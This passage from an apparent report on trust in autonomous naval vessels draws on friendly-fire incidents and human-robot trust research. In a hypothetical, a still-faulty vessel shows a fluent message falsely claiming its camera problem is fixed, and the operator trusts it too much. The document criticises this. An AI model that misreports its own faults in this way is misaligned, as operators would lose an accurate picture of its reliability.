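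Her earlier trust makes the drop harder to find. If she checked all 20 contacts by eye, she would almost certainly notice it. But software that is right 95% of the time doesn't seem to need a full check, so she checks four. There is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four labels are correct. She accepts the other 16 unchecked, and about five of them are wrong.

An average accuracy of 70% can also hide a difference between the two sides of the vessel. The software might still be right 95% of the time to starboard and only 45% of the time to port, where the blast hit. The operator would then do best to accept the starboard labels and check every port one. An operator who hears only that the vessel "has a damaged sensor" might distrust both sides and discard good information.

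*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students each supervised four simulated aerial drones. Software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, the labels from all four drones were always correct, while for others, one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time. In half the conditions, students received the accuracy rates in advance and feedback after every answer.

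Students with a faulty drone and no information rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Only the informed students gave the faulty drone a rating that matched its accuracy, but they performed just slightly better than the uninformed group. Shaw gave the informed students accuracy rates and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

In earlier laboratory work that Lee and See review, by contrast, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The results may differ because those operators could tell the machines apart more easily. A commander with ten medium vessels from the same yard is probably closer to the students with four identical drones, and may trust the damaged vessel too much and the nine undamaged ones too little.

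Telling the operator the new accuracy is therefore worthwhile, but nobody knows that figure immediately after a hit. Escorted trials can give a rough estimate if someone on the crewed ship records how often the vessel's labels were wrong.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the data from its Aegis combat system were accurate. Even so, people often cite the case as a warning about trusting such systems.

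Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, turning hard at 30 knots with one of its guns jammed. The captain gave the order to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. In that time his crew made two serious errors.

The first concerned the aircraft's identity. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and the airliner sent a civilian code throughout. A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds he did not move the area his query covered, so the console was still querying the airfield after the airliner had flown on. The console then displayed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

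The second error was about height. The airliner climbed steadily, and the ship's system put it at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away. But a petty officer reported, with growing urgency, that it was descending towards the ship. Several sailors later remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The investigators found that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

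The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the aircraft's correct height on a small display in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He testified that the people who gave the report had always been reliable and that "I had no reason to doubt them". His mistake was to trust his colleagues without checking the display. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides noted a height of 11,000 feet and judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because he had detected no radar signals from it.

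Too little trust is not a complete explanation either. The sailor who announced the F-14 believed a reading on his console without realising that it might belong to another aircraft, which is closer to misuse. The displays also made mistakes easier. The large screens the captain watched could not show changes in altitude, so someone had to work out the trend from numbers on a small display. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the Navy to look at adding an "ascending" or "descending" label.

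Senior officers disagreed about how much the height report mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The investigators were American, as was the ship, and they had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. But the finding about height rests on the ship's own tapes, which contradict what its crew reported.

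### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the Patriot air-defence system accepted wrong classifications from it. In the early hours of 23 March, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because of a fault aboard the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

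The Patriot case looks much more like misuse than the Vincennes case does. The board noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later made a similar criticism and said that such automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. Iraq fired few missiles, while many friendly aircraft were flying. As in the example of the 10,000 tracks, even a small error rate could make a large share of the alarms false.

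Yet it's hard to say what a crew with well-calibrated trust would have done in that minute. The board found that the classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Training had focused on generic threats and had not taught the crew to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have shown that the system was wrong. The board thought the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it if the crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the threat had been a real missile.

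"Too much trust" describes the organisation that wrote the rules and the training better than it describes the soldiers at the console, who had no figure for how often the system misidentified aircraft as missiles and few ways to find out. A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but on Vincennes it would have given the officers another reason to disregard the correct altitude their system showed.

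### Experiments with sailors and Marines

Most research on trust uses students, and naval experiments are fewer and smaller. One of the more useful, *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* (Conceição, Sousa and colleagues, 2023), looked at people who meet an uncrewed vessel at sea rather than operate one. It questioned 73 students at a naval academy and 37 professional mariners, most of them from the Portuguese Navy. Each participant worked through six encounters with another ship: four crossings, an overtaking and a head-on approach. The other ship was randomly assigned to be crewed, uncrewed or of unknown type. Before each encounter, participants read the relevant collision rule, which was the same for all three types.

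Respondents to the questionnaire were mildly favourable: trust in automation averaged 3.6 out of 5 and overall confidence in autonomous ships 3.2, although familiarity with them averaged only 2.6. In a later stage, 33 participants steered through similar encounters in a simulator. They tended to pass uncrewed and unidentified ships at a greater distance than crewed ones, and took longer before doing so.

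Conceição and colleagues ask why people who say they trust automation should act differently under the same rule. Distrust is one possible answer, but uncertainty about the other ship seems to have mattered more, since participants also kept further away from ships of unknown type. Giving an unfamiliar vessel extra room is also good seamanship. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that each encounter needed more participants.

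One study found no evidence that participants with high confidence in autonomous ships manoeuvred differently from those with low confidence. That may mean questionnaires predict behaviour badly. The result may also reflect the analysis, which split participants into two groups at the median score and so treated people just above and just below it as opposites.

U.S. Marines' *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (2020) describes a study that the Naval Postgraduate School in California ran with Marines at a mock town in Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. The Marines "trained" a real robot, a small tracked one, to clear rooms, using a virtual environment similar to a computer game. They then judged its performance from a nearby safe room. They had good reason to care whether the robot could do the job, because room clearing is common and very dangerous in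 urban fighting. The article covers the study's design but not its results. Most sailors' experience will also be different, because the Marines had taught the robot themselves and seen it learn, whereas a crew usually receives a vessel with its software already installed.

Dorton and Harper asked people with experience in intelligence work to recall an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Early results included nine accounts from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. The user's ability to understand the tool's output was a factor in eight of the nine accounts, and the tool's usefulness was a factor in six. Errors or false alarms featured in three of the five accounts of lost trust. Nobody mentioned predictability, and one participant explained that submarine warfare is always ambiguous.

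One of these users, whose job was to intercept enemy signals, found his tool good at pointing out signals that a person might miss but poor at identifying them, so he used it only to find signals. His trust was specific in the way Lee and See recommend, and he reached it by learning how the tool worked. The nine stories show that some sailors keep using a system they know is flawed, provided they know where the flaws are. There are too few stories to show how common any of this is, and people remember dramatic events better than months of uneventful use.

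### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some researchers object to using the word "trust" for machines. Shaw notes that Dekker and Woods, two specialists in how people work with machines, questioned in 2002 whether trust is worth studying in this field. One argument against the word is that we trust a friend partly because we believe she wishes us well and would feel bound by a promise, while a sonar classifier has no wishes and makes no promises. Lee and See concede that automation lacks intentions, and that loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people.

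Using the word "trust" can also cause practical harm. If an admiral hears that sailors "don't trust" a new vessel, he may order a campaign to change their attitude when the problem is the vessel's bad radar. If he hears that the radar misses one small boat in eight, engineers know what to fix and operators know what to plan around. On this view, a navy should test its systems, tell the people who use them how often they fail, and reserve the word "trust" for people.

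A common argument is that operators have to decide whether to trust a system before the evidence is complete. To be 95% confident that a system works at least 99% of the time, a navy needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. No crew will run that many on a vessel that was hit the same morning. Test results also apply to the conditions of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The operator still has to accept or reject the next contact, and her attitude to the system affects her decision.

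Trust can also be measured well enough to be useful. In one set of experiments that Lee and See review, an equation for how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on automation. In another, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Their trust fell quickly with either partner when performance declined, but it was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when they knew the partner was a machine.

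A 2021 article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that a naval aviator's confidence in an aircraft rests on thousands of hours of flying it, built-in tests before each flight, and the signature of the plane captain, the sailor who checks the aircraft. Much of a pilot's trust in the aircraft is therefore trust in the people who looked after it. The article recommends the same approach for autonomous aircraft, with a robotics specialist signing for the software.

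The reply describes the operator's position convincingly but doesn't support "building trust" as an aim in itself. If a reliability figure exists for the current conditions, an officer should use it. If a sailor's low opinion of a vessel matches its failure rate, the sailor needs a better vessel. Once a vessel is damaged, the old figure no longer applies. The officer then has to rely on the account of whoever inspected the vessel, a few hours of trials and her own judgement, and she may have to decide before the next attack whether to use it.

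## How trust is lost and repaired after a failure

An operator who saw an autonomous vessel misidentify an armed boat as driftwood will remember the error after technicians replace the faulty camera. Whether or not the new camera works, her trust may stay low for weeks, or it may return within the hour because nothing else has gone wrong.

Researchers call efforts to restore trust "trust repair". De Visser, Pak and Shaw proposed an early framework for it in 2018 and urged designers to treat people's dealings with autonomous systems as more like a relationship between two people than the use of a tool. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) follows them in defining trust repair as something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after a violation has lowered it. A violation can be an innocent mistake. On a ship, a technician's signature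 or a month without errors can also restore trust, so here the term covers anything that restores a person's trust after a failure, whether or not the system has improved.

### How far trust falls and how fast it returns

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured trust after every use of an automated aid instead of once at the end. In each of 40 trials, their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from the aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and a failure lowered trust further when the participant's final answer was wrong.

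This imbalance may be rational. In a made-up example where each failure takes 10 points off an operator's trust and each success adds 2, her trust rises over time only if the system is right more than about 83% of the time. Such a rule would serve her fairly well if most of her systems ought to be more reliable than that.

Trust often returns without any special effort. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) put drivers in a simulated self-driving car that malfunctioned. Trust dipped, then recovered as the car drove on without errors. It did not dip among drivers who had received clear information about the system's limits beforehand. A navy could easily brief a crew in the same way before it receives its first uncrewed vessel, though the briefing would only cover failures that somebody had foreseen.

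The timing of a failure also affects trust. Desai and colleagues (2013) found that people lost trust in a robot whose reliability dropped early in a run, but that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not detect the loss. A navy that surveys a crew only after a long deployment could therefore miss a loss of trust in the first week.

People also distinguish between kinds of failure. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), failures of competence mainly lowered participants' trust in the robot's performance, while apparent breaches of integrity lowered their moral trust in it. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared two explanations a partner gave for a violation. Calling it an error restored all the measured aspects of trustworthiness, but calling it a choice restored only perceived ability. A crew might forgive a vessel that left its station because of a broken compass sooner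 than one whose software had ranked another task above protecting the crew. The second vessel's software worked as designed, so the crew would have good reason to expect the same behaviour again.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short reflection period, in tasks like those on a building site. Participants felt better about the interaction after the apology, but their belief in the robot's reliability recovered only partly. Failures damaged trust less when the robot delivered objects than when it supplied information, and supplying information is a scouting vessel's main job. Trust rose and fell sharply among participants aged 18 to 24, who soon lost the trust that the apology had restored. Many junior sailors are that age, but a single laboratory study is weak evidence about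 them.

### Methods of trust repair

Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual methods of repairing trust: explanations, apologies, denials and promises. A system can also display its uncertainty or perform well again. The table applies each to a vessel that missed a small boat.

| Method | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "Salt water in a connector blocked the camera" |
| Apology | "Sorry for missing the boat" |
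| Denial | "The camera worked correctly, so the fault was elsewhere" |
| Promise | "The next search will find every boat" |
| Showing uncertainty | "Fishing boat, 60% confident" |
| Renewed performance | Fifty correct labels in a row |

In one of Esterwood and Robert's experiments, which ScienceBlog describes, 164 people checked the work of a virtual robot loading boxes onto a conveyor belt. The researchers programmed the robot to pick some wrong boxes and then give an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, such as "I'll do better next time and get the right box". They then tested repeated failures with 240 participants, according to Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!*. After several mistakes, no message fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst.

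When researchers script a robot's mistakes in advance, its promise to do better has no effect on which box it picks next. Participants who stop believing the promise are therefore judging the robot correctly, though researchers usually count this result as a failure of trust repair.

In 2025 Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants, each comparing some form of trust repair with none. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was very small. Esterwood called it statistically significant but too small to be "practically meaningful". An average can hide cases where a method works well, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists possible explanations for the mixed results, including timing, severity, and how human the robot looks. Still,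 a navy shouldn't expect an apology or explanation to restore much trust.

Of seven earlier studies of apologies, three found that they repaired trust, three found that they didn't, and one found that an apology made matters worse. Timing may partly explain the disagreement. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had 319 people take part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology or a promise helped if it came when the robot next asked them to follow, but not if it came straight after the mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes evacuation research of this kind as favouring repair during a violation over repair afterwards, and tests an explanation given during the violation. The best time to attempt a repair is therefore unsettled.

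Of the repair strategies tested, denial has the worst record, though it worked in one study. In *I don't believe you* (Sebo, 2019), 82 people played a game with a robot that broke their trust. They were most likely to retaliate when the violation looked like a breach of integrity and the robot then denied it. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justification, promise and denial all worked in its game. While playing, its participants also trusted a modern synthetic voice more than an older robot voice, but they reported the opposite on questionnaires.

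When a system tries to repair trust with a promise, the operator can check whether it keeps that promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews work in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler kinds of trust repair. This reaction is sensible because the operator has learnt that both the system and its messages are unreliable.

Compensation requires the system to do something about the failure. In the online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective repair and made people more willing to work with the robot again. A vessel that failed to detect a boat could compensate by searching the area again with a different sensor.

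Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) tested how an artificial teammate's statements of uncertainty and apologies affect trust, with one group of civilians and another of military personnel. Participants searched a simulated house with advice from the teammate, which gave wrong advice halfway through. In both groups, trust was higher when the advice came with a statement of uncertainty. Among civilians, stating uncertainty also reduced the drop in trust after the wrong advice, and an apology helped trust recover. Neither effect appeared in the military group.

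Showing uncertainty is the most promising of these messages for a warship because it comes before the operator decides. If a vessel is right about roughly 60% of the contacts it marks "60% confident", the operator knows which ones to check. After damage, someone has to test again whether the vessel's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Two repaired vessels

Two hypothetical medium vessels, Alder and Birch, each missed a small boat during an attack. Technicians replaced a wet connector in Alder's camera, and its software now mislabels 2 contacts in 100, but nobody told the operator and the screen looks the same as before. Birch still has its fault and mislabels 20 contacts in 100, but its screen displays a fluent message saying that spray interfered with the camera, the software has adjusted, and the problem won't recur.

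The operator receives 100 contacts from each vessel and has time to check half of the 200. Assume that a check always reveals a wrong label. The message reassures her about Birch, so she checks only 20 of its contacts and 80 of Alder's. On average, she will miss 16 wrong labels among Birch's unchecked contacts and fewer than one among Alder's. If she had used all 100 checks on Birch, she would have missed only about 2, all from Alder.

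Birch's message raised her trust in the vessel without making it any better, so she relied on it too much. She would probably discover this, because 20 checks should turn up about four errors, but by then the other 16 errors would already be on the chart.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used a similar message for a robot that had gone to the wrong room. The message said that the cameras had been smudged and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. The study classes long explanations like this, but not apologies with promises, as detailed and relevant information. That description is fair only if the explanation is true, which an operator 50 kilometres away can't check by inspecting the lens.

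Repairing trust in software is also unlike repairing trust in a person, because an apology from software is weaker evidence of change. A colleague who apologizes may be ashamed and has a reputation to protect, whereas software can display the same apology whether or not anyone has fixed it.

Alder is the best argument for trust repair. Esterwood writes in University of Michigan's *Robot* that people may never give an improved robot the chance to do better, which wastes the improvement. Alder's operator wasted most of her 80 checks this way. A note from the technician saying what he replaced and how he tested it would have helped her more than an apology. An honest note about Birch would say that its camera is unreliable and nobody knows why. That note would help her make better decisions, but it would count as a failure in most of these experiments because it would lower her trust.

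### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 fighters in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jets, which were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthis. The first missile shot down one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation almost a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives one of the fullest accounts.

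Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly: identification friend or foe (IFF), the kind of transponder query that the Vincennes and Patriot crews also used, and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ reports that the IFF faults were intermittent and sometimes left old data on the screen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

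The crew had watched these faults for weeks, but the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. They also found that sailors at several levels relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

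In most experiments on trust repair, the same person sees the failure and later decides whether to rely on the system. On Gettysburg, sailors who knew about the fault had gone off watch. Their replacements had no recent experience of a failure to make them cautious, so no one had to persuade them to trust the system again.

Intermittent faults make this worse because the system performs well between failures. If a fault blocks one friendly reply in ten at random, the next ten replies still have a 35% chance of all arriving. An operator who sees only those ten could reasonably conclude that someone has fixed the fault.

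A crew that knows about a fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system should interpret a missing reply differently. In an invented example, 90% of the contacts approaching a carrier are friendly aircraft and 10% are missiles, which never reply. If IFF gets a reply from 99% of the friendly aircraft, a contact that doesn't reply has a 92% chance of being a missile. If a fault blocks half of those replies, a contact that doesn't reply has an 82% chance of being friendly. Telling the incoming watch about the fault could therefore reverse their conclusion about the contact.

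Over-reliance on equipment was only part of the cause. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and one official on the group's staff told investigators he would have liked more than two days of practice together. Sailors across the group still had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to the findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

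The Navy's public explanation put more weight on people than on equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistake. Its summary of the shootdown leaves out the faulty equipment. Yet officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. If the corrections work, crews will have good reason to trust the system more, though they still need to know which faults remain.

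The shootdown also damaged confidence in the people in charge. A personal account by one of the aviators appeared on social media before the investigation came out. Air Force Times reports that, according to the investigators, the aircrew were upset because they saw little accountability and nobody preventing a repeat. The Navy did not publish the names or punishments of those it disciplined, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and skill level. No one has published a measure of how far the pilots trusted Gettysburg afterwards, or how far its sailors trusted IFF.

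### What combat adds

Business Insider reports that the investigators thought tiredness may have played a part in the shootdown. In a study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, they checked the aid more carefully, not less, but did worse on secondary tasks. On a ship, telling the next watch about an intermittent fault could easily become one of those secondary tasks. The findings may not apply to months of broken sleep at sea, because the study tested only one night of sleep loss in a laboratory.

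Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. A robot first led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, navigating badly on the way for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had just seen it fail. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not take the route they knew.

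Probably few of those participants had been trained to evacuate the building, and some may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in danger. A sailor who has practised an escape route blindfolded would be less likely to follow the robot. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a recent failure will make people cautious. Under time pressure, people who have no plan of their own can be drawn to a machine that gives a definite answer.

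**Loss and blame.** No one died in the Gettysburg incident. If an autonomous vessel's failure killed people aboard the destroyer it was supposed to protect, the crew would probably react far more strongly than players do in a box-loading game, and experimenters can't ethically reproduce that reaction. Some sailors might refuse to work with the vessel again, while others might rather send it into danger than another friend. Fear of blame could also affect operators in different ways. They may accept every warning if they expect punishment for overruling a correct one, or hesitate over a real missile if they expect punishment for a wrongful shot.

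After an automated system fails, a commander who needs the ship back at once may take the crew's silence for confidence in the system. That confidence is harder to inspect than physical damage. When the carrier Truman collided with a merchant ship off Egypt in February 2025, workers in Greece removed damaged parts of its exterior and fitted bulkheads inside to keep the weather out. The carrier then returned to combat in the Red Sea, and the Navy left the full repair for a later overhaul. Postponing the repair was probably reasonable, because engineers could inspect the damage and the temporary bulkheads. Staffing is also a problem after a failure. A senior official told Breaking Defense that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled, which leaves few rested people to replace a watch team that has been shaken.

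Mechanics work under the same pressure. Truman lost another fighter in May 2025 when an arresting cable failed during a landing. Investigators wrote that tired sailors had cut corners on maintenance and on the checks that should have caught the mistake. A technician's signature is one of the best reasons to trust a repaired vessel, but it is also less reliable when the technician is exhausted.

### Attachment to robots

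Sailors may also keep trusting a machine because they are fond of it. In research published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used. The specialists called the robots tools, but many named them, and some painted the name on the side. They described feeling angry, frustrated and sometimes sad when an explosion destroyed a robot.

Carpenter wondered whether such feelings might make soldiers reluctant to send a robot into danger. Her interviewees said these feelings did not affect their decisions. Their answers are useful but limited evidence, since few professionals would admit to risking a mission for a machine, and people don't always notice what influences them.

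Attachment differs from trust, since a bomb-disposal specialist can be fond of a robot and still know that its arm sticks. Attachment may even help with maintenance, because the person who named the robot knows its faults better than anyone. It becomes dangerous when loyalty replaces that knowledge. For example, the two aviators whom a Corsair rescued off Oman might understandably trust such boats more than their failure rate warrants. Operators may feel less affection for a large uncrewed vessel than a team feels for a small robot it carries, cleans and repairs every day, particularly if the operators have only seen the vessel on a screen.

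### From students to sailors

Participants in laboratory studies usually have little to lose. McKenna and colleagues point out that research on trust in robots often overlooks the vulnerability of the person who trusts, although the usual definition of trust includes it. A student whose robot picks the wrong box might lose a few points in a game, whereas the operator of a damaged vessel could lose the ship and can't withdraw as a study participant can.

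Sailors also know much more about their equipment. They train on it for months, can ask the technician who opened the casing, and have orders about when to use it, so a message on a screen should matter less to them. In the comparison by Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, civilians responded to the apology but the military group did not, which supports that view. But a single online task can't separate the effect of military culture from that of other differences between the two groups.

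In the laboratory, failures affected trust more than successes did. This seems plausible for sailors too, because the effect appeared when people judged an aid by its results and didn't depend on friendly messages. Promises should also lose their effect after repeated failures on a ship, where the crew sees the same vessel every day. The exact laboratory figures for how far trust drops and how many good results restore it are unlikely to apply at sea.

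A naval experiment could come much closer to the real problem without putting anyone in danger. Researchers could put pairs of watches in a ship simulator with an intermittent IFF fault. The first watch would see the system fail, and the second would take over halfway through. Some of the incoming watches would receive a written fault report and others a reassuring message. The researchers would record whether the incoming watches identified friendly aircraft correctly and how much they said they trusted the system.

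## How people supervise many vessels and take back control

The operator of several uncrewed vessels does supervisory control, which means that software steers the vessels and she steps in when necessary. Unlike a sailor coming on watch aboard a cruiser, who takes over one ship's faults, she takes over a different set of faults from each vessel and knows them only through screens and a radio link.

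Researchers have studied this job more in aircraft than in boats. *Human-machine interaction for unmanned surface systems*, a review of 67 uncrewed craft, found that the literature mostly described a pilot and that nobody had yet determined what any of the people involved needed on their screens. In *What factors may influence decision-making*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) used an aerial drone accident as a case study because they knew of no suitable autonomous ship accident.

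### One operator's watch

Suppose an operator aboard a destroyer takes over four medium vessels at 8 p.m., all searching for small boats. She first gives each vessel a search area, a top speed, a minimum distance from other ships, and a route with 500 metres of leeway on either side. The leeway determines how often a vessel alerts her. Every current would set off an alert if the leeway were only 50 metres, but at two kilometres a vessel with a bad compass could stray far from its route before she found out.

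For the next two hours she checks each vessel's position, fuel and camera picture in turn. A sailor aboard would feel the hull slam or hear an engine change pitch. Lynch and colleagues call what navigators learn this way "ship sense". A remote operator has to get the same information from numbers and pictures, so she has more to read.

At 10:10 p.m. she gets an alert that the third vessel has left its route, and she has to find out why. The vessel may be giving way to a fishing boat, in which case steering it back could cause a collision. A current may have pushed it sideways. Or its satellite receiver may be wrong and the vessel may still be on its route. She opens the camera, looks for other boats and compares the reported position with the destroyer's radar. At 12 knots the vessel covers about 370 metres a minute. If she takes 40 seconds to notice the alert and 80 to understand it, the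 vessel travels about 740 metres before she acts.

Then she intervenes, preferably with the smallest change that will work. She can move a point on the route, order the vessel to stop, or steer it by hand. Steering by hand gives her the most control but takes all her attention. Afterwards she has to return control to the software, check that it has accepted, and catch up on the three vessels she hasn't looked at for five minutes.

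### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this arrangement in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the rare, hard cases but loses the practice needed to handle them, because the software does all the ordinary work.

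Bainbridge was concerned about knowledge as well as manual skill. When an alarm sounds, an operator who has been running the process by hand already knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next, but one who has only been watching must work this out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. She also cited research suggesting that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

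Supervising more vessels gives an operator more practice at steering by hand. If each vessel needs steering by hand once in 200 hours, an operator who supervises one vessel in four-hour watches does it once in 50 watches. With ten vessels, she does it once in five watches, but each time she is also responsible for nine other vessels.

Simulators can supply some of the missing practice. But as Bainbridge pointed out, they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, and the software is least likely to handle those faults.

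The ironies matter less where a simple action is always safe. An operator who can press "stop" and leave a 24-foot boat drifting in open water hardly needs a helmsman's skill. But stopping a 145-ton vessel directly ahead of an aircraft carrier is dangerous. A navy that wants to rely on lightly trained supervisors should therefore first establish where its vessels can stop safely.

### How many vessels one person can run

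Robotics researchers have a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. Then:

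vessels per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each vessel can run alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10 vessels. After she finishes with the first vessel, the other nine take her 18 minutes, and then the first needs attention again.

After damage or jamming, the same vessel might run alone for only 4 minutes and then need 4 minutes of attention. One operator could then supervise only 4 ÷ 4 + 1 = 2 vessels, so a group of ten would need five operators instead of one.

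Damage to one vessel also reduces how many others the operator can run. The damaged vessel takes up half of her time and each healthy vessel takes a tenth, so she can run only five of the nine healthy vessels in her original ten. The other four need another operator or have to stop.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings and the operator as well as the vessel's software. Olsen and Goodrich point out that it shrinks as obstacles become denser, so a vessel that needs little help in open ocean may need a lot in a strait. An operator who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner, which shortens the neglect time in practice. A designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, but then the robot does less work.

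The formula assumes that a supervisor attends to each vessel in turn, but several vessels may need help at once. If each of ten vessels needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance at any moment that two or more need it. Jamming raises that chance because it affects every vessel in the area at once.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting to the formula. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They put both kinds of delay beside interaction time:

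vessels per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With four minutes of waiting, the healthy group falls from ten vessels to 18 ÷ (2 + 4) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell stress that even this is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Waiting time also increases with the size of the group, because each added vessel lengthens the queue for the others.

Before an operator can help a vessel, she has to remember what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time but couldn't measure it separately, because mouse clicks don't show when an operator has understood a problem.

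Finally, the basic formula assumes the operator is busy throughout her watch. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the operator with ten healthy vessels should have seven. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a group of robots and also found signs that people may do better below their maximum capacity. The operator needs spare time to respond when a vessel is hit.

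### Tests with sailors, students and boats

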